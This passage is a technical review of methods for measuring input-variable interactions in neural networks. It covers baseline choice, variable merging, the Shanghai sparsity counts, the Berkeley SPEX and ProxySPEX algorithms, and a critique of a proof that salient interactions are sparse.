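Log odds suit questions about how strongly each word counts as evidence, and probabilities suit questions about how often the output will change, so neither scale is the true one. Researchers have also used several others. The 2024 paper by Kang and colleagues uses an overall sentiment score for the film review about acting. *SPEX* uses the network's raw output for the favourable class when it analyses reviews. For questions with written answers, it uses a measure of how likely the model is to repeat its original answer, and for the trolley problem, it uses the log probability of "True" minus that of "False". Because the scales differ, interaction strengths can't be compared across these analyses.

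Some interactions keep their sign under any change of scale that preserves the order of the scores. For example, "never" lowers the score when "fails" is masked and raises it when "fails" is present. Both effects keep their direction on every such scale, so the interaction stays positive, although its size changes. The sign of the interaction between "clever" and "lovely" can change, because each word raises the score whether or not the other is masked, and the sign depends on the sizes of those increases.

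### Choosing baseline values that make interactions fewer

Measuring interactions in a neural network requires choosing how to represent an absent input variable, a choice game theorists never had to make for absent players. *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values* (Ren, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) argues that there is no obvious right choice and that a bad one creates interactions that aren't there. Suppose a network recognises a bird from its forehead, eyes and beak together. If the analyst masks the forehead by blurring it, the network may still partly recognise the forehead, and some of the three-part effect then appears as an interaction between the eyes and the beak. If the analyst paints all three parts black, the black shapes may form a line, and the network may respond to that line.

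Their mathematical example has two variables and a score of w(x₁ − 2)(x₂ − 3), for an input with x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 4. If the baseline values are 2 and 3, masking either variable makes the score zero, so the only nonzero effect is w, for the pair. If both baseline values are 1, the score is 2w with both variables masked, −2w with only the first present, −w with only the second present and w with both present. The AND effects are then −4w and −3w for the single variables and 6w for the pair, plus a constant term of 2w. Changing only the baseline values has turned one interaction into four terms. In general, m wrong baseline values can split one interaction of this kind into as many as 2^m terms.

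The researchers reverse this reasoning to find the right baseline values. They define the true absence of a variable as the state that triggers the fewest salient interactions, and search for the baseline values that come closest to that state. Counting interactions directly would take too long, so the search penalises low-order effects instead, because wrong baseline values tend to split a high-order interaction into many low-order ones.

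To compare baselines, they masked random patches of images and measured how much interaction strength remained, after subtracting the amount that pure white noise produces. The figures below are fractions of the strength in the original image, so lower is better by their standard:

| Baseline | Handwritten digits | Small colour photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.17 | 0.66 |
| Average value | 0.30 | 0.80 |
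| Blurred | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Values likely given the rest of the image | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Learned | 0.22 | 0.12 |

The average value is the best of the conventional choices for digits and the worst for photographs, so none of them is a safe default. The learned values do best on both, but the search for them was designed to reduce interactions, which are also what the test measures. The sample was also small, with 20 images of each kind.

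A more independent check used invented functions whose correct baseline values are known to be 0 or 1. The search found at least 98% of those values. On a second collection of functions, it found between 87% and 92% of the 61 values that the researchers could determine. But here too, "correct" means the value that gives the simplest description in terms of ANDs. The evidence from real data is weaker. The researchers report that white noise triggers far fewer salient interactions than ordinary images do, which fits the idea that absence means few interactions. On census data, the learned values made occupation more important than marital status for predicting income, a result the researchers call "somewhat consistent with our life experience".

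If a variable's absence is defined by whichever baseline value leaves the fewest interactions, a short list is partly a result of the definition and can't count as a discovery about the network. Ren and colleagues' later work on sparse concepts limits this problem by letting each baseline value move from the average by at most a tenth of the variable's standard deviation. This limit is sensible, but on 20 samples from a table of television news data, even these small shifts usually left fewer strong interactions than using the average as the baseline for the same network.

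A broader objection, which applies to both learned and conventional baselines, is that masked inputs are unlike the training data. With ten image patches, 1,023 of the 1,024 scores come from pictures with at least one patch masked, and nothing in training required the network to give sensible outputs for them. The interactions might then describe how the network responds to damaged pictures rather than whole ones. Ren and colleagues reply that an input that looks unnatural to a person need not trigger anything abnormal in a particular network, and that one should check the network's response instead of judging by appearance. That is fair, but a normal response to a masked picture doesn't show that the network processes it in the same way as a whole one, and counting interactions can't determine whether it does.

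An alternative is to fill the gaps with realistic values, given the variables that remain. This keeps the inputs natural, but it can assign strong effects and interactions to variables that the network ignores. Suppose a table lists the same temperature in Celsius and in Fahrenheit, and a network uses only the Celsius column to add an amount a to the score. With fixed baseline values, Celsius has the effect a and Fahrenheit has none. With realistic filling, the Fahrenheit column determines the missing Celsius value, so either column alone produces the full score. The formula then gives a for Celsius, a for Fahrenheit and −a for the pair.

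*Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) points out that, for the Shapley-Taylor index, a variable that the function ignores is guaranteed to get no effect if missing values are drawn from the variables' overall distribution, but not if they depend on the values that remain. However, drawing from the overall distribution can bring back unnatural inputs, such as one whose temperature is listed as both 5 degrees Celsius and 90 degrees Fahrenheit.

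### What happens when variables are merged

Moving from fine input variables to coarser ones also changes the interactions in a predictable way. *SPEX* uses words as the variables for reviews, whole sentences for questions about encyclopedia articles, and a grid of 48 cells for a photograph.

Merging variables i and j into one unit u means that the analyst only ever masks both or neither. Effects that involve neither variable stay the same. For any set S of other variables, the new effect is the sum of three old ones:

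I(S with u) = I(S with i) + I(S with j) + I(S with i and j)

In the three-variable example, merging variables 1 and 2 leaves four scores: 0 for neither unit, 3 for the merged unit, 0.5 for variable 3 and 4.5 for both. The merged unit has an effect of 1 + 0 + 2 = 3, and its interaction with variable 3 is 0 + 0 + 1 = 1. The interaction between variables 1 and 2, the strongest in the original list, is now part of the merged unit's own effect, and the third-order interaction is now second-order. If variables 1 and 3 are merged instead, the merged unit's interaction with variable 2 is 3.

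If "never fails" is treated as a single unit, its effect is −1.20 − 1.46 + 3.14 = 0.48, which doesn't show that each word has a negative effect on its own. Positive and negative terms can also cancel completely, so merging variables can remove an interaction as well as lower its order. Splitting variables can add interactions. Language models often process long words in pieces, and if the pieces are separate variables, some of the interactions will only reflect how words are spelled.

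A similar change occurs when the analyst masks only some of the variables and leaves the rest of the input in place, which is common with long inputs. The effect of a set then includes its interactions with everything left in place. If variable 3 is always present, for example, the interaction between variables 1 and 2 is 3, as calculated earlier, instead of 2. Statements about order, such as "most interactions involve two or three variables", therefore depend on the context and on the units chosen as variables, since three phrases may contain twelve words.

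### Which conclusions survive a change of convention

A defender of the method can accept all this and reply that measurements usually depend on conventions. Height above sea level depends on how sea level is defined, but surveyors still agree on which of two mountains is higher. If researchers state the score, baseline values, units, formula and threshold, and keep them fixed, then any difference between two networks' interactions has to come from the networks.

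This is right, and it justifies much comparative work. But a change of convention for interactions doesn't affect all networks equally, whereas moving the zero point for height shifts all mountains by the same amount. For example, one network might learn an AND of ten variables and another the parity rule for ten light switches. In the AND form, the first network has one interaction and the second has 1,023. In the parity form, the first needs 1,024 coefficients and the second needs only one and a constant. The choice of convention therefore changes which network looks simpler, even though each comparison uses the same convention for both. Learned baseline values add another complication, because the same search may find different values for different networks.

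The number of salient interactions and the exact ranking of the sets are thus among the results least likely to carry over to another definition or setting. A zero for one particular set is little more likely to carry over, as variables 1 and 3 showed. Other conclusions usually stay the same when only the definition changes. If a variable adds the same amount whatever else is unmasked, all the definitions described here give it no interactions. They also give the same highest order, as long as their order limits allow it. This is because, in the conversion formula, I(S) depends only on the Fourier coefficients of S and of larger sets. If there are no coefficients above order three, there are no AND effects above order three.

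This agreement requires exact zeros, which are rare in real networks. The formula multiplies by (−2)^|S|, so a Fourier coefficient of 0.001 for a set of ten variables, which most analysts would ignore, becomes an AND effect of about 1. A claim that a network has almost no high-order interactions may therefore depend on which form was used.

The most secure conclusions are those that researchers have tested by changing the input, as in the synonym test on the trolley problem. That test's result would be just as valid if researchers had picked the same four words using a different index or by guessing.

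## Do trained networks rely on only a few interactions?

If an input has ten variables, an analyst can run the network on all 1,024 masked versions of it and count every interaction. Zhang's group has done this for many networks and reports a few dozen salient interactions per input. A text of several hundred words has far too many masked versions to run, so the evidence for long inputs comes from methods that search for the strongest interactions. A group at Berkeley developed the main methods.

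### Counts for about ten variables

The earliest counts were rough. Ren and colleagues found that 10 to 100 interactions were enough to approximate the scores of most networks they tried. Li and Zhang then counted salient interactions in a wider range of networks, including small networks for tic-tac-toe endgames and for indoor location from wifi signals, image networks that recognised handwritten threes or faces with glasses, and PointNet and PointNet++ for point clouds. They called an interaction salient if its absolute effect exceeded 5% of the largest effect in the same input. Each input had about 20 to 80 salient interactions.

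For the faces and the point clouds, people marked out the variables by hand. A face had nine (forehead, left eye, right eye, nose, left cheek, right cheek, mouth, chin and hair), and so did a motorbike. Nine variables have 512 subsets, so 20 salient interactions are about 4% of the possible ones and 80 are about 16%. Most of the possible interactions are weak, but 80 is still a lot for a face with only nine parts.

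Zhang and colleagues repeated the count in 2026 with larger networks:

| Networks | Inputs | Variables |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 and three ResNets, for photographs | 1,000 images, one from each ImageNet category | 10 image blocks |
| Qwen2.5, DeepSeek-R1 distilled models and Phi-4, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters | 100 sentences on topics such as trade and public health | 10 words or phrases, chosen by hand |
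| PointNet | 100 motorbikes | 9 parts, marked by hand |

For the photographs, the researchers divided the output of an early layer of the network into a grid of 25 blocks. They used the ten blocks with the strongest average activation as the variables and never masked the other 15. Even the "fully masked" picture therefore kept 60% of its blocks, and the results describe interactions among the ten blocks when the other 15 are present. For the language models, the researchers picked phrases that made sense as units, which hides any interaction between the words inside a phrase.

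An interaction counted as salient if its strength exceeded 2% of the average difference between the scores for full and fully masked inputs. Ten variables gave 2,048 candidate interactions, counting AND and OR effects separately, and PointNet had 1,024. The networks averaged between 10.2 and 79.1 salient interactions per input.

The researchers also tested how well the 100 strongest interactions for each input, plus a constant, could predict the network's score on every masked version. R² was 0.997 and varied by only about 0.002 between networks. The typical error was therefore about 5% of the scores' standard deviation, which would be about 0.1 if the log odds had a standard deviation of 2.

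The counts were similar in small and large language models. Zhang and colleagues take this to mean that sparsity is intrinsic to what a network learns, not a by-product of its size. They may be right, but the comparison used the same number of variables, threshold and fitting procedure for every language model, which could partly explain the similar counts.

### What the counts include

The counts of salient interactions include the effects of single variables. If ten variables each had a strong effect and the effects added up, the count would be ten even though no variables interacted. The lowest average in the 2026 study, 10.2, is about what such a network would give. The highest average, 79.1, can't be explained this way, because at most ten of those effects can belong to single variables.

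The two thresholds aren't equivalent either. Suppose unmasking a typical input raises the score by 2, because one strong interaction adds 8 and others subtract 6. Li and Zhang's threshold would be 5% of 8, or 0.4, while the 2026 threshold would be 2% of 2, or 0.04. An effect of 0.1 would then be negligible under Li and Zhang's threshold but salient under the 2026 one. The near agreement between the two ranges, 20 to 80 and 10.2 to 79.1, is therefore weaker evidence of replication than it seems.

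The fit with 100 interactions also included some that weren't salient. For the network with 10.2 salient interactions per input, about 90 of the 100 terms were below the threshold. The salient interactions may well account for most of the scores by themselves, but the R² of 0.997 is for all 100 interactions.

Using 100 terms replaces the 1,024 scores with about a tenth as many numbers, though the analyst also has to record which set each number belongs to. If the 1,024 scores were independent draws from a normal distribution, the 100 largest of their 1,024 Fourier coefficients would reproduce about 43% of the variance. Choosing from 2,046 AND and OR effects might do somewhat better, but it could not get anywhere near 99.7%, so the networks' scores clearly have a great deal of structure.

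But random scores are an easy standard to beat. In a random table, masking one more patch of sky changes the score as much as masking everything, and few useful functions behave that way. A more demanding comparison would be the R² from the ten single variables alone. If those ten already reached 0.95, the other 90 terms would explain only a small remainder.

The R² figure also gives most weight to inputs with about half their variables masked. Of the 1,024 versions of a ten-variable input, 672 keep four to six variables, and only 11 keep nine or ten. A list could predict the scores very well on average and still be inaccurate for the original input and its closest variants, which users usually want to explain.

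### How much comes from the fitting procedure?

The search for AND and OR effects favours short lists, but it can't cut 2,046 effects to a few dozen unless the scores have regularities. It could still account for much of the difference between, say, 40 interactions and 150.

One measurement from the Berkeley group avoids this problem. In *Learning to Understand*, Kang and colleagues calculated complete lists of AND effects for inputs with about 20 variables, without adjusting the scores to make the lists shorter. They tested ten inputs per model on a decision-tree model for diagnosing breast cancer and two versions of BERT, one for sentiment and one for multiple-choice questions. For each model, a few thousand of the million or so AND effects brought R² close to 1.

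A few thousand interactions out of a million is well under 1%, a smaller share than 100 out of 2,046. But it is many more than a person could read, and far more than Zhang's group reports for ten variables. "Sparse" can mean a small share of the possible interactions or a small number of them. Each added variable doubles the number of possible sets, so for longer inputs even a small share can be a large number.

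It would help to count the salient interactions in an untrained network with the same architecture but random parameters, as a control. Zhang and colleagues report no counts for untrained networks or random functions. Li and Zhang did use randomly chosen sets as a control, but only to judge how far the salient interactions of two networks overlap. Kang and colleagues cite 2018 work by Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis, who argue that most settings of a network's parameters produce simple functions. If that carries over to interaction counts, an untrained network might also have only a few salient interactions. The counts would still describe trained networks correctly, but a low count would no longer be evidence that training had produced concepts.

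### Searching for interactions in long inputs

A review of 1,000 words has about 10³⁰¹ masked versions. An analyst can run the network on only a tiny fraction of them, and so must assume something about the interactions in order to estimate them. The Berkeley methods assume sparsity, meaning that only a few interactions have much effect on the output.

The algorithm in *Learning to Understand* searches for AND effects under this assumption. If only K of the effects are nonzero, the number of model calls grows in proportion to K times the number of variables n, instead of doubling with each variable. If it is also true that no interaction involves more than t variables, the number of calls grows only as K · t · log n. The second result uses an idea that the economist Robert Dorfman described in the 1940s for testing soldiers for syphilis. When a disease is rare, a laboratory can mix many blood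 samples and test the mixture, because one negative result clears everyone in the group. Strong interactions are also rare, so a well-designed mask can rule out many sets of variables at once.

These guarantees hold when the remaining effects are exactly zero or the noise is limited. Real networks were too noisy for this search, so Kang and colleagues kept the general plan in *SPEX* but looked for Fourier coefficients instead. The method has four steps.

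**Designing the masks.** SPEX gives each word a random tag of eight binary digits. It then makes a mask from each of the 256 possible eight-digit binary strings. A word stays in the text if the number of positions where its tag and the string both have a 1 is odd. Words with the same tag are therefore always kept or masked together.

**Collisions.** Applying the Fourier formula to the 256 scores gives only 256 numbers. There are vastly more coefficients than that, so each number is the sum of the coefficients of many different sets. In the "never fails" example, the coefficients are −0.045 for the constant, −0.185 for "never", −0.055 for "fails" and 0.785 for the pair. If the two words have the same tag, the network runs only with both words (score 0.98) or neither (0.50). The average of these scores is 0.74, which is the constant plus the pair's coefficient. Half the difference, (0.50 −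 0.98)/2 = −0.24, is the sum of the two single-word coefficients. If few coefficients are large, most sums will contain at most one large coefficient, as 0.74 does here.

**Identifying the set.** To find which set the large coefficient in the sum of 0.74 belongs to, SPEX repeats the runs with some words flipped, meaning they are masked where they were kept before and kept where they were masked. Flipping a word reverses the sign of every coefficient whose set contains it. With "never" flipped, the two scores are −0.70 and −0.96. Their average is −0.83, and the change of sign shows that the set contains "never". Flipping "fails" also gives −0.83, so the set contains "fails" too. The three averages (0.74, −0.83 and −0.83) have a mean size of 0.80, close to the pair's true coefficient of 0.785.

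Flipping one word at a time would take 1,000 extra rounds for a 1,000-word review, so SPEX flips groups of words instead. A change of sign then shows that the interaction contains an odd number of words from the group. SPEX chooses the groups using an error-correcting code, which engineers normally use to protect digital messages. The sender adds check digits, each recording whether a certain group of digits has an odd or even number of ones, and the receiver uses the checks that fail to locate the wrong digits. SPEX treats the words in an interaction as the wrong digits. Its code corrects up to five errors, so it can identify any set of up to five words, and 55 groups are enough for a text of between about 1,000 and 2,000 words. Noise and smaller coefficients sometimes give a group the wrong sign, and each wrong sign also counts as one of the five errors, so the code can correct at most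 two wrong signs when an interaction has three words.

SPEX does this with three separate sets of random tags. Two large coefficients that collide under one set usually fall into different sums under another. Once SPEX has identified a coefficient, it subtracts it from every sum that includes it. This often leaves another large coefficient alone in its sum, where SPEX can decode it. SPEX repeats these steps until it can't decode any more coefficients.

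A review of more than about 1,000 words requires 3 × 256 × 56 = 43,008 model calls, where the 56 counts one unflipped round and 55 flipped ones. The same design uses 21,504 calls for 12 to 36 words, so running every mask takes fewer calls below about 15 words.

### What SPEX found

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on a smaller version of BERT, using 160 film reviews. They measured R² on random masks, as they did when comparing the indices. The per-word column below shows the best result among methods that assign each word one separate effect.

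| Words in review | Coefficients found | R², SPEX | R², per-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–15 | 370 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| 16–31 | 209 | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| 32–63 | 150 | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| 64–127 | 118 | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| 128–255 | 114 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| 256–511 | 100 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| 512–1,013 | 86 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 1,024–2,047 | 82 | 0.71 | 0.59 |

The best evidence for sparsity comes from the reviews of 32 to 63 words, in the middle of the table. For these, the researchers also fitted a model with a term for every word and every pair of words. That model has 528 to 2,016 terms, depending on the review's length, and its R² was 0.90. SPEX did slightly better with about 150 terms. Unlike the exact match of the AND form, this is a real test, because SPEX predicted scores for random masks that had no special role in the fitting.

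Interactions are much less sparse for the shortest reviews. For reviews of 8 to 15 words, SPEX kept an average of 370 coefficients, and the paper reports that this was on average 37% of the possible ones. Many of these are probably tiny, since SPEX has no salience threshold like the one used in the Shanghai counts. Even so, SPEX kept far more than a few dozen interactions.

For the longest reviews, the paper gives a share of nonzero coefficients of about 10⁻³⁰². This figure means very little, because any list that fits in a computer is a tiny share of 2¹⁰²⁴ sets. The design also limits the number of coefficients, since it has only 768 sums to decode. In these reviews SPEX found 82 coefficients for more than 1,000 words, so most words received no effect, alone or with others. An R² of 0.71 leaves 29% of the variance unexplained. Either many weak effects make up the rest, in which case the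 network is not very sparse on long texts, or SPEX missed some strong interactions. The measurements don't distinguish between these explanations. The researchers warn that SPEX can fail if the interactions aren't sparse.

Randomly masked versions of a long text also differ greatly from the original. A random mask of a 1,000-word review almost always keeps between 450 and 550 words. The R² for such a review therefore measures how well an explanation predicts the network's scores when about half the words are missing. In a second test that stayed closer to the original text, Kang and colleagues used each explanation to choose a few words to mask, aiming to change the full text's score as much as possible. On long inputs, masking the words chosen by SPEX changed the score more than masking those chosen by per-word methods, so at least some of what SPEX found applies to the text as written.

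Interactions mattered more when a language model had to answer questions. The researchers ran a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on questions about several encyclopedia articles, with whole sentences as variables. For 8 to 15 sentences, SPEX reached an R² of 0.87 with 108 coefficients, against 0.38 for the best method that gives each sentence a separate effect. For 64 to 127 sentences, it reached 0.63 against 0.53. On another set of questions, which required counting and arithmetic, R² for passages of 32 to 63 words was 0.58 for SPEX and 0.29 for the per-word methods. The film reviews may thus overstate sparsity, because adding up the separate effects of the words already predicts most of a review's score.

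### Boosted trees as a stand-in for the network

Tens of thousands of model calls per input take a lot of compute when the model is large. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number about tenfold by training a simpler model to imitate the network. It masks the input at random, records the network's scores, and fits gradient-boosted trees to them. A decision tree predicts a score through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether "never" is masked. In boosting, each new tree corrects the errors that the earlier trees left.

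The Fourier coefficients of a tree can be computed exactly from the scores at its leaves. Suppose a tree splits first on "never" and then on "fails". With "never" masked, the scores are 0.50 without "fails" and −0.96 with it, so their average is −0.23 and half their difference is 0.73. With "never" present, the scores are −0.70 and 0.98, so the average is 0.14 and half the difference is −0.84. The two branches are then combined in the same way. The average of 0.73 and −0.84 is −0.055, the coefficient of "fails", and half their difference is 0.785, the coefficient of the pair. The researchers do this for every tree, add up the results, and keep the strongest coefficients. About 200 were enough to match the accuracy of the full set.

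The tests of ProxySPEX covered film reviews and arithmetic passages of 256 to 512 words, questions with 64 to 128 sentences of source text, and captioned photographs with 60 to 85 words and image patches. The number of calls depended on the length, with a 256-word review taking between 4,096 and 16,384 and a question with 64 sentences taking between 768 and 3,072. On average, the predictions were about 15 to 25% more accurate than those of a per-word model with the same number of calls. SPEX itself matched the per-word model only near the top of these ranges of calls. Because training the trees takes time, ProxySPEX reduced total running time by less than it reduced the number of calls. It was about three times faster for the reviews and five times faster for the photographs.

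The method can also handle other kinds of variables. In one experiment, the variables were 50,000 training images, and the score was how confidently a network trained on half of them classified a test image. The trees showed pairs of near-duplicate images whose effects were redundant and groups of different images that helped only in combination.

### Do strong interactions come with their subsets?

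ProxySPEX works because trees are good at finding interactions whose smaller parts also matter. A tree is built one split at a time, and it can only begin to find an interaction if one of the variables makes some difference alone. For the staircase light with a switch at each end, neither switch alone changes the average brightness, so splitting on either one first doesn't improve the tree's predictions. Butler and colleagues confirmed that trees perform poorly on artificial functions built from ten random parity functions of five variables each.

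To see whether real networks are easier, they took 20 inputs from each of two tasks, film reviews and captioned photographs, and ran SPEX until R² was above 0.9. They then listed the sets of variables with the strongest coefficients and checked what fraction of each set's subsets with one variable fewer were also on the list. The average was above 80% for every list length they tried. They could also build up nearly every set one variable at a time without leaving the list. A stricter check, which requires every subset to be on the list, gave lower figures for longer lists.

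This is good evidence that trees will work on such tasks, but weaker evidence about how networks combine words. The only smaller subset of a single word is the empty set, so every single word scores 100% as long as the constant is on the list. The average would still be 90% if a list of 100 had the constant, 79 single words and 20 pairs, with only one word of each pair also listed on its own. The pattern also comes from coefficients that SPEX fitted, on inputs where it worked well.

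The choice of parity functions matters even more. An AND of three words, such as "take", "it" and "easy", becomes eight equally strong coefficients in the parity form, one for every subset of the three words. A network that responded only to the whole phrase, and not to any smaller part of it, would therefore still pass the strictest version of the test. The hierarchy of Fourier coefficients doesn't imply that the subsets of a strong AND interaction also have strong effects.

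### How far Berkeley's work confirms sparsity

The Berkeley group cites papers by Zhang's group in Shanghai as a reason to expect sparsity, but it used its own inputs, masks and algorithms, and mostly different networks. It also describes the scores with parity functions, while Zhang's group uses ANDs and ORs. A function can be sparse in one form and not in the other, so agreement between the two groups might seem surprising.

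Sparsity in both the AND and parity forms is less surprising if the important interactions are of low order. An AND of three variables becomes at most eight parity coefficients, so 30 such ANDs become at most 240, and fewer if their subsets overlap. The reverse conversion is similar, so any function with a moderate number of low-order terms is fairly sparse in both forms. The Berkeley results therefore fit the Shanghai counts if most of the strong interactions involve only a few variables, but they would also fit many other low-order functions.

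The Berkeley work gives solid independent support for one version of the claim, that a few hundred terms or fewer can predict a network's scores on masked inputs, for texts of up to about 60 words. It doesn't reproduce the count of a few dozen, and for texts of several hundred words it shows only that a short list predicts the scores better than separate credits for each word. The Berkeley papers also rest less on sparsity than the work of Zhang's group does. They use sparsity to make the search feasible, and a predictive list of 200 coefficients meets their goal whether or not any coefficient on it is a concept.

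## Under what conditions must the interactions be few?

Counting the salient interactions in existing networks can't show that the next network will also have few. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2023; presented at ICLR 2024) instead proves that, under certain conditions, the number of salient AND interactions in a single input is limited. The first author is Qihan Ren, not Jie Ren, who led the group's papers on sparse concepts and baseline values. All the conditions concern how the network's score changes when input variables are masked, so the proof applies to any architecture.

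### What the proof assumes

The proof uses the average score ū(m), which is the mean of v(S) − v(none) over all sets S of exactly m variables. In the three-variable example used earlier, the single variables score 1, 0 and 0.5, so ū(1) = 0.5. The pairs score 3, 1.5 and 0.5, so ū(2) = 1.67. The full input scores 4.5, so ū(3) = 4.5.

There are three assumptions:

- **Order limit:** I(S) = 0 whenever S has more than M variables, for some M smaller than n.
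- **Monotonicity:** ū(m′) ≤ ū(m) whenever m′ ≤ m.
- **Decay limit:** ū(m′) ≥ (m′/m)^p · ū(m) whenever m′ ≤ m, for some positive constant p.

The argument for the order limit is that a network is unlikely to learn a pattern as fragile as an AND of 100 variables, which would vanish if any one of them were missing. The paper also gives a stricter version, in which all the network's derivatives above order M are zero. This implies the order limit because, in a Taylor expansion around the baseline, an interaction among k variables comes only from terms containing all k of them, and those terms involve derivatives of order k or higher. Few real networks meet the stricter version exactly, but the proof needs only the order limit.

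Monotonicity means that the network becomes more confident, on average, as more of the input is visible. Individual variables can still lower the score. The "never fails" example breaks this assumption if those two words are the only variables, because the average score relative to the fully masked version drops to −1.33 with one word visible, then rises to 0.48 with both.

The decay limit keeps the average score from falling too fast as variables are masked. With p = 1, halving the number of unmasked variables leaves at least half of the average score, and with p = 2 it leaves at least a quarter. If every variable adds a fixed amount, ū(m) is proportional to m and p is 1. The three-variable example needs a p of about 2.45, because its average drops from 4.5 to 1.67 when one variable is masked.

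These conditions are meant to be sufficient for sparsity, but they aren't necessary. For example, a network whose only effect is an AND of two variables is almost as sparse as possible, but no value of p satisfies the decay limit because ū(1) is zero and ū(2) is positive.

### From average scores to a count

The proof starts from an identity:

ū(m) = sum over k from 1 to M of [C(m,k) / C(n,k)] · A(k)

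Here A(k) is the total effect of all interactions of order k, with positive and negative effects offsetting each other, and C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k variables out of n. The fraction is the probability that all k variables in a particular set are kept when the analyst keeps m variables at random. If five of ten variables are kept, this probability is 10/45 for a given pair and 10/120 for a given triple. The score of a masked input is the sum of the effects of the interactions whose variables are all kept, so the average score weights each A(k) by this probability. In the three-variable example, A(1) = 1.5 and A(2) = 2, which gives ū(2) = (2/3) · 1.5 + (1/3) · 2 = 1.67, as before.

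Setting m′ = 1 in the decay limit gives the average ū(m) an upper bound of m^p · ū(1), and monotonicity gives it a lower bound of 0. The weighted sum of the totals must therefore stay between these bounds for every m, which restricts how large the totals can be.

This is easiest to see when M = 2. In that case A(1) = n · ū(1) and A(1) + A(2) = ū(n). With 100 variables and p = 1.5, ū(100) lies between 0 and 1,000 · ū(1), so A(2) lies between −100 and 900 times ū(1). For larger M, Ren and colleagues show that each total has the form

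A(k) = (λ(k) · n^(p+δ) + lower powers of n) · ū(1)

where λ(k) is between −1 and 1 and δ is a correction to the exponent. If δ is small, the totals grow roughly as n^p.

A small total does not imply few interactions, because large positive and negative effects can cancel. The proof therefore uses the cancellation share η(k), which is A(k) divided by the sum of the absolute effects of order k. Despite its name, it is the share that remains after cancellation. If three pairs have effects of 10, −5 and −3, the total is 2, the absolute effects add up to 18, and the share is 0.11.

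Each salient interaction has an absolute effect of at least the threshold τ, so the number R(k) of salient interactions of order k satisfies

R(k) ≤ |A(k)| / (τ · |η(k)|)

Suppose that in the 100-variable example a pair is salient if its effect is at least ū(1). If the share is 0.5, the bound allows at most 1,800 of the 4,950 pairs to be salient. If the share is 0.1, the bound is 9,000, which is more than the total number of pairs, so it does not limit how many can be salient.

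### How much the assumptions really exclude

Average scores depend only on the total effect at each order, so a few interactions can give the same scores as many that cancel. For example, a network could have ten variables that each add 1 on their own. At every order from two to nine, half the sets could have an effect of +1 and half −1, with one set left at zero where the number of sets is odd. All the totals above order one would be zero, so ū(m) = m, as if the variables didn't interact. With M = 9 and p = 1, this network satisfies all three assumptions, yet 1,020 of its 1,023 possible effects are nonzero and equally strong.

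The bound excludes such a network only through the cancellation share, which is zero here. Ren and colleagues treat near-complete cancellation as a separate case and accept that the bound is much higher there. They argue that the bound remains useful as long as the share isn't exponentially small, but their assumptions don't set a positive lower limit on the share.

Measuring the share doesn't make the proof predictive either. By definition, A(k)/η(k) is the sum of the absolute effects of order k. An analyst who knows the share has already calculated the interactions, and could get the bound by dividing that sum by τ. None of the assumptions are needed for this, because the bound holds for any list of numbers.

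The order limit is also weak when M is close to n. Consider an OR of nine variables out of ten, which outputs 1 if any of the nine is present. Its average output is 0.9 when one of the ten variables is present and 1 when two or more are. This satisfies all three assumptions with M = 9 and p of about 0.15. Yet the rule has 511 effects when written as ANDs, each +1 or −1. Effects of the same order all have the same sign, so cancellation between them can't explain why there are so many.

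The theorem still holds for this OR because δ is about 2. The total for order five is 126, although n^p is only about 1.4. The paper gives an upper limit on δ, but that limit depends on the totals themselves and can be large.

The assumptions exclude more sets when M is much smaller than n, but the order limit then excludes most of them. With 100 variables and M = 3, that limit leaves only 166,750 of about 10³⁰ sets, even without the monotonicity or decay assumptions.

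### The checks on three language models

Ren and colleagues tested the theory on three language models from 2022 and 2023 with 1.3 to 7 billion parameters, which is small by today's standards. The inputs came from 1,000 passages in SQuAD, a reading comprehension dataset. Each model had to predict the next meaningful word after at least 30 words of text. The researchers masked only words from a chosen ten, which gives 1,024 possible sets of masked words.

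| | OPT-1.3B | LLaMA-7B | Aquila-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs meeting monotonicity | 89.9% | 84.5% | 87.5% |
| Salient interactions, inputs meeting it | 29 | 51 | 30 |
| Salient interactions, other inputs | 43 | 80 | 66 |
| Average upper bound | 198 | 293 | 184 |

The value of p was around 0.9 to 1.5, so masking reduced the scores about as gradually as it would if the words' effects added up. The bounds were roughly six to seven times the actual counts and equal to 18% to 29% of the number of possible sets. They also varied widely between inputs. For OPT-1.3B, the standard deviation of the bound was 189, almost as large as the average.

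The inputs that broke monotonicity had 1.5 to 2.2 times as many salient interactions as the others, which fits the idea that monotonicity goes with sparsity. But even for those inputs, fewer than a tenth of the possible sets of variables had salient interactions on average, and the theorem doesn't explain why.

Several choices made the checks easier to pass. For example, the researchers set M = 9 for ten variables, so the order limit excluded only the interaction among all ten. At that setting, the nine-variable OR would also have passed. Setting M = 3 would have left just 175 non-empty sets, which is below all three average bounds, but the theory would then have required the assumption that every interaction among more than three variables was zero.

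They also discarded passages where the model predicted a stop word such as "the", and passages where unmasking the ten words raised the log odds by less than 1 for OPT-1.3B, 2 for LLaMA-7B or 3 for Aquila-7B. It is reasonable to study confident predictions, but when a passage's score barely rises from start to finish, the averages are likely to dip along the way. The monotonicity percentages therefore apply to a selected group of passages.

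The counts also come from adjusted scores. Before counting, the researchers used a fitting procedure to change each score by up to 4% of the difference between the scores of the full and the fully masked input, choosing the changes that made the interactions sparser. They used the same adjustment for their main evidence for the order limit, the plots that show high-order effects close to zero. Removing noise makes sense because it accumulates fastest in high-order effects, but the plots can't show how large those effects were in the original scores.

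The salience threshold was 5% of the largest effect. The paper defends such thresholds by arguing that most effects below them are exactly zero, because adding and subtracting many scores would rarely give a tiny nonzero result by chance. Yet it also reports that most effects below the threshold decline roughly exponentially in strength, which suggests many small effects rather than true zeros.

### Networks that need many interactions

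Ren and colleagues describe several kinds of network whose interactions would not be sparse. One adds random noise to every score, which violates the limit on interaction order.

Another example is a network that detects sky by looking for a blue patch in any of many positions. This rule is a large OR, so describing it takes a long list of ANDs. They say that it breaks the order limit, which is true if the OR has more than M variables. They propose treating the whole OR as a single concept, removing it, and describing what remains with ANDs. That is sensible, but sparsity then depends on adding a new kind of term whenever ANDs describe a rule badly.

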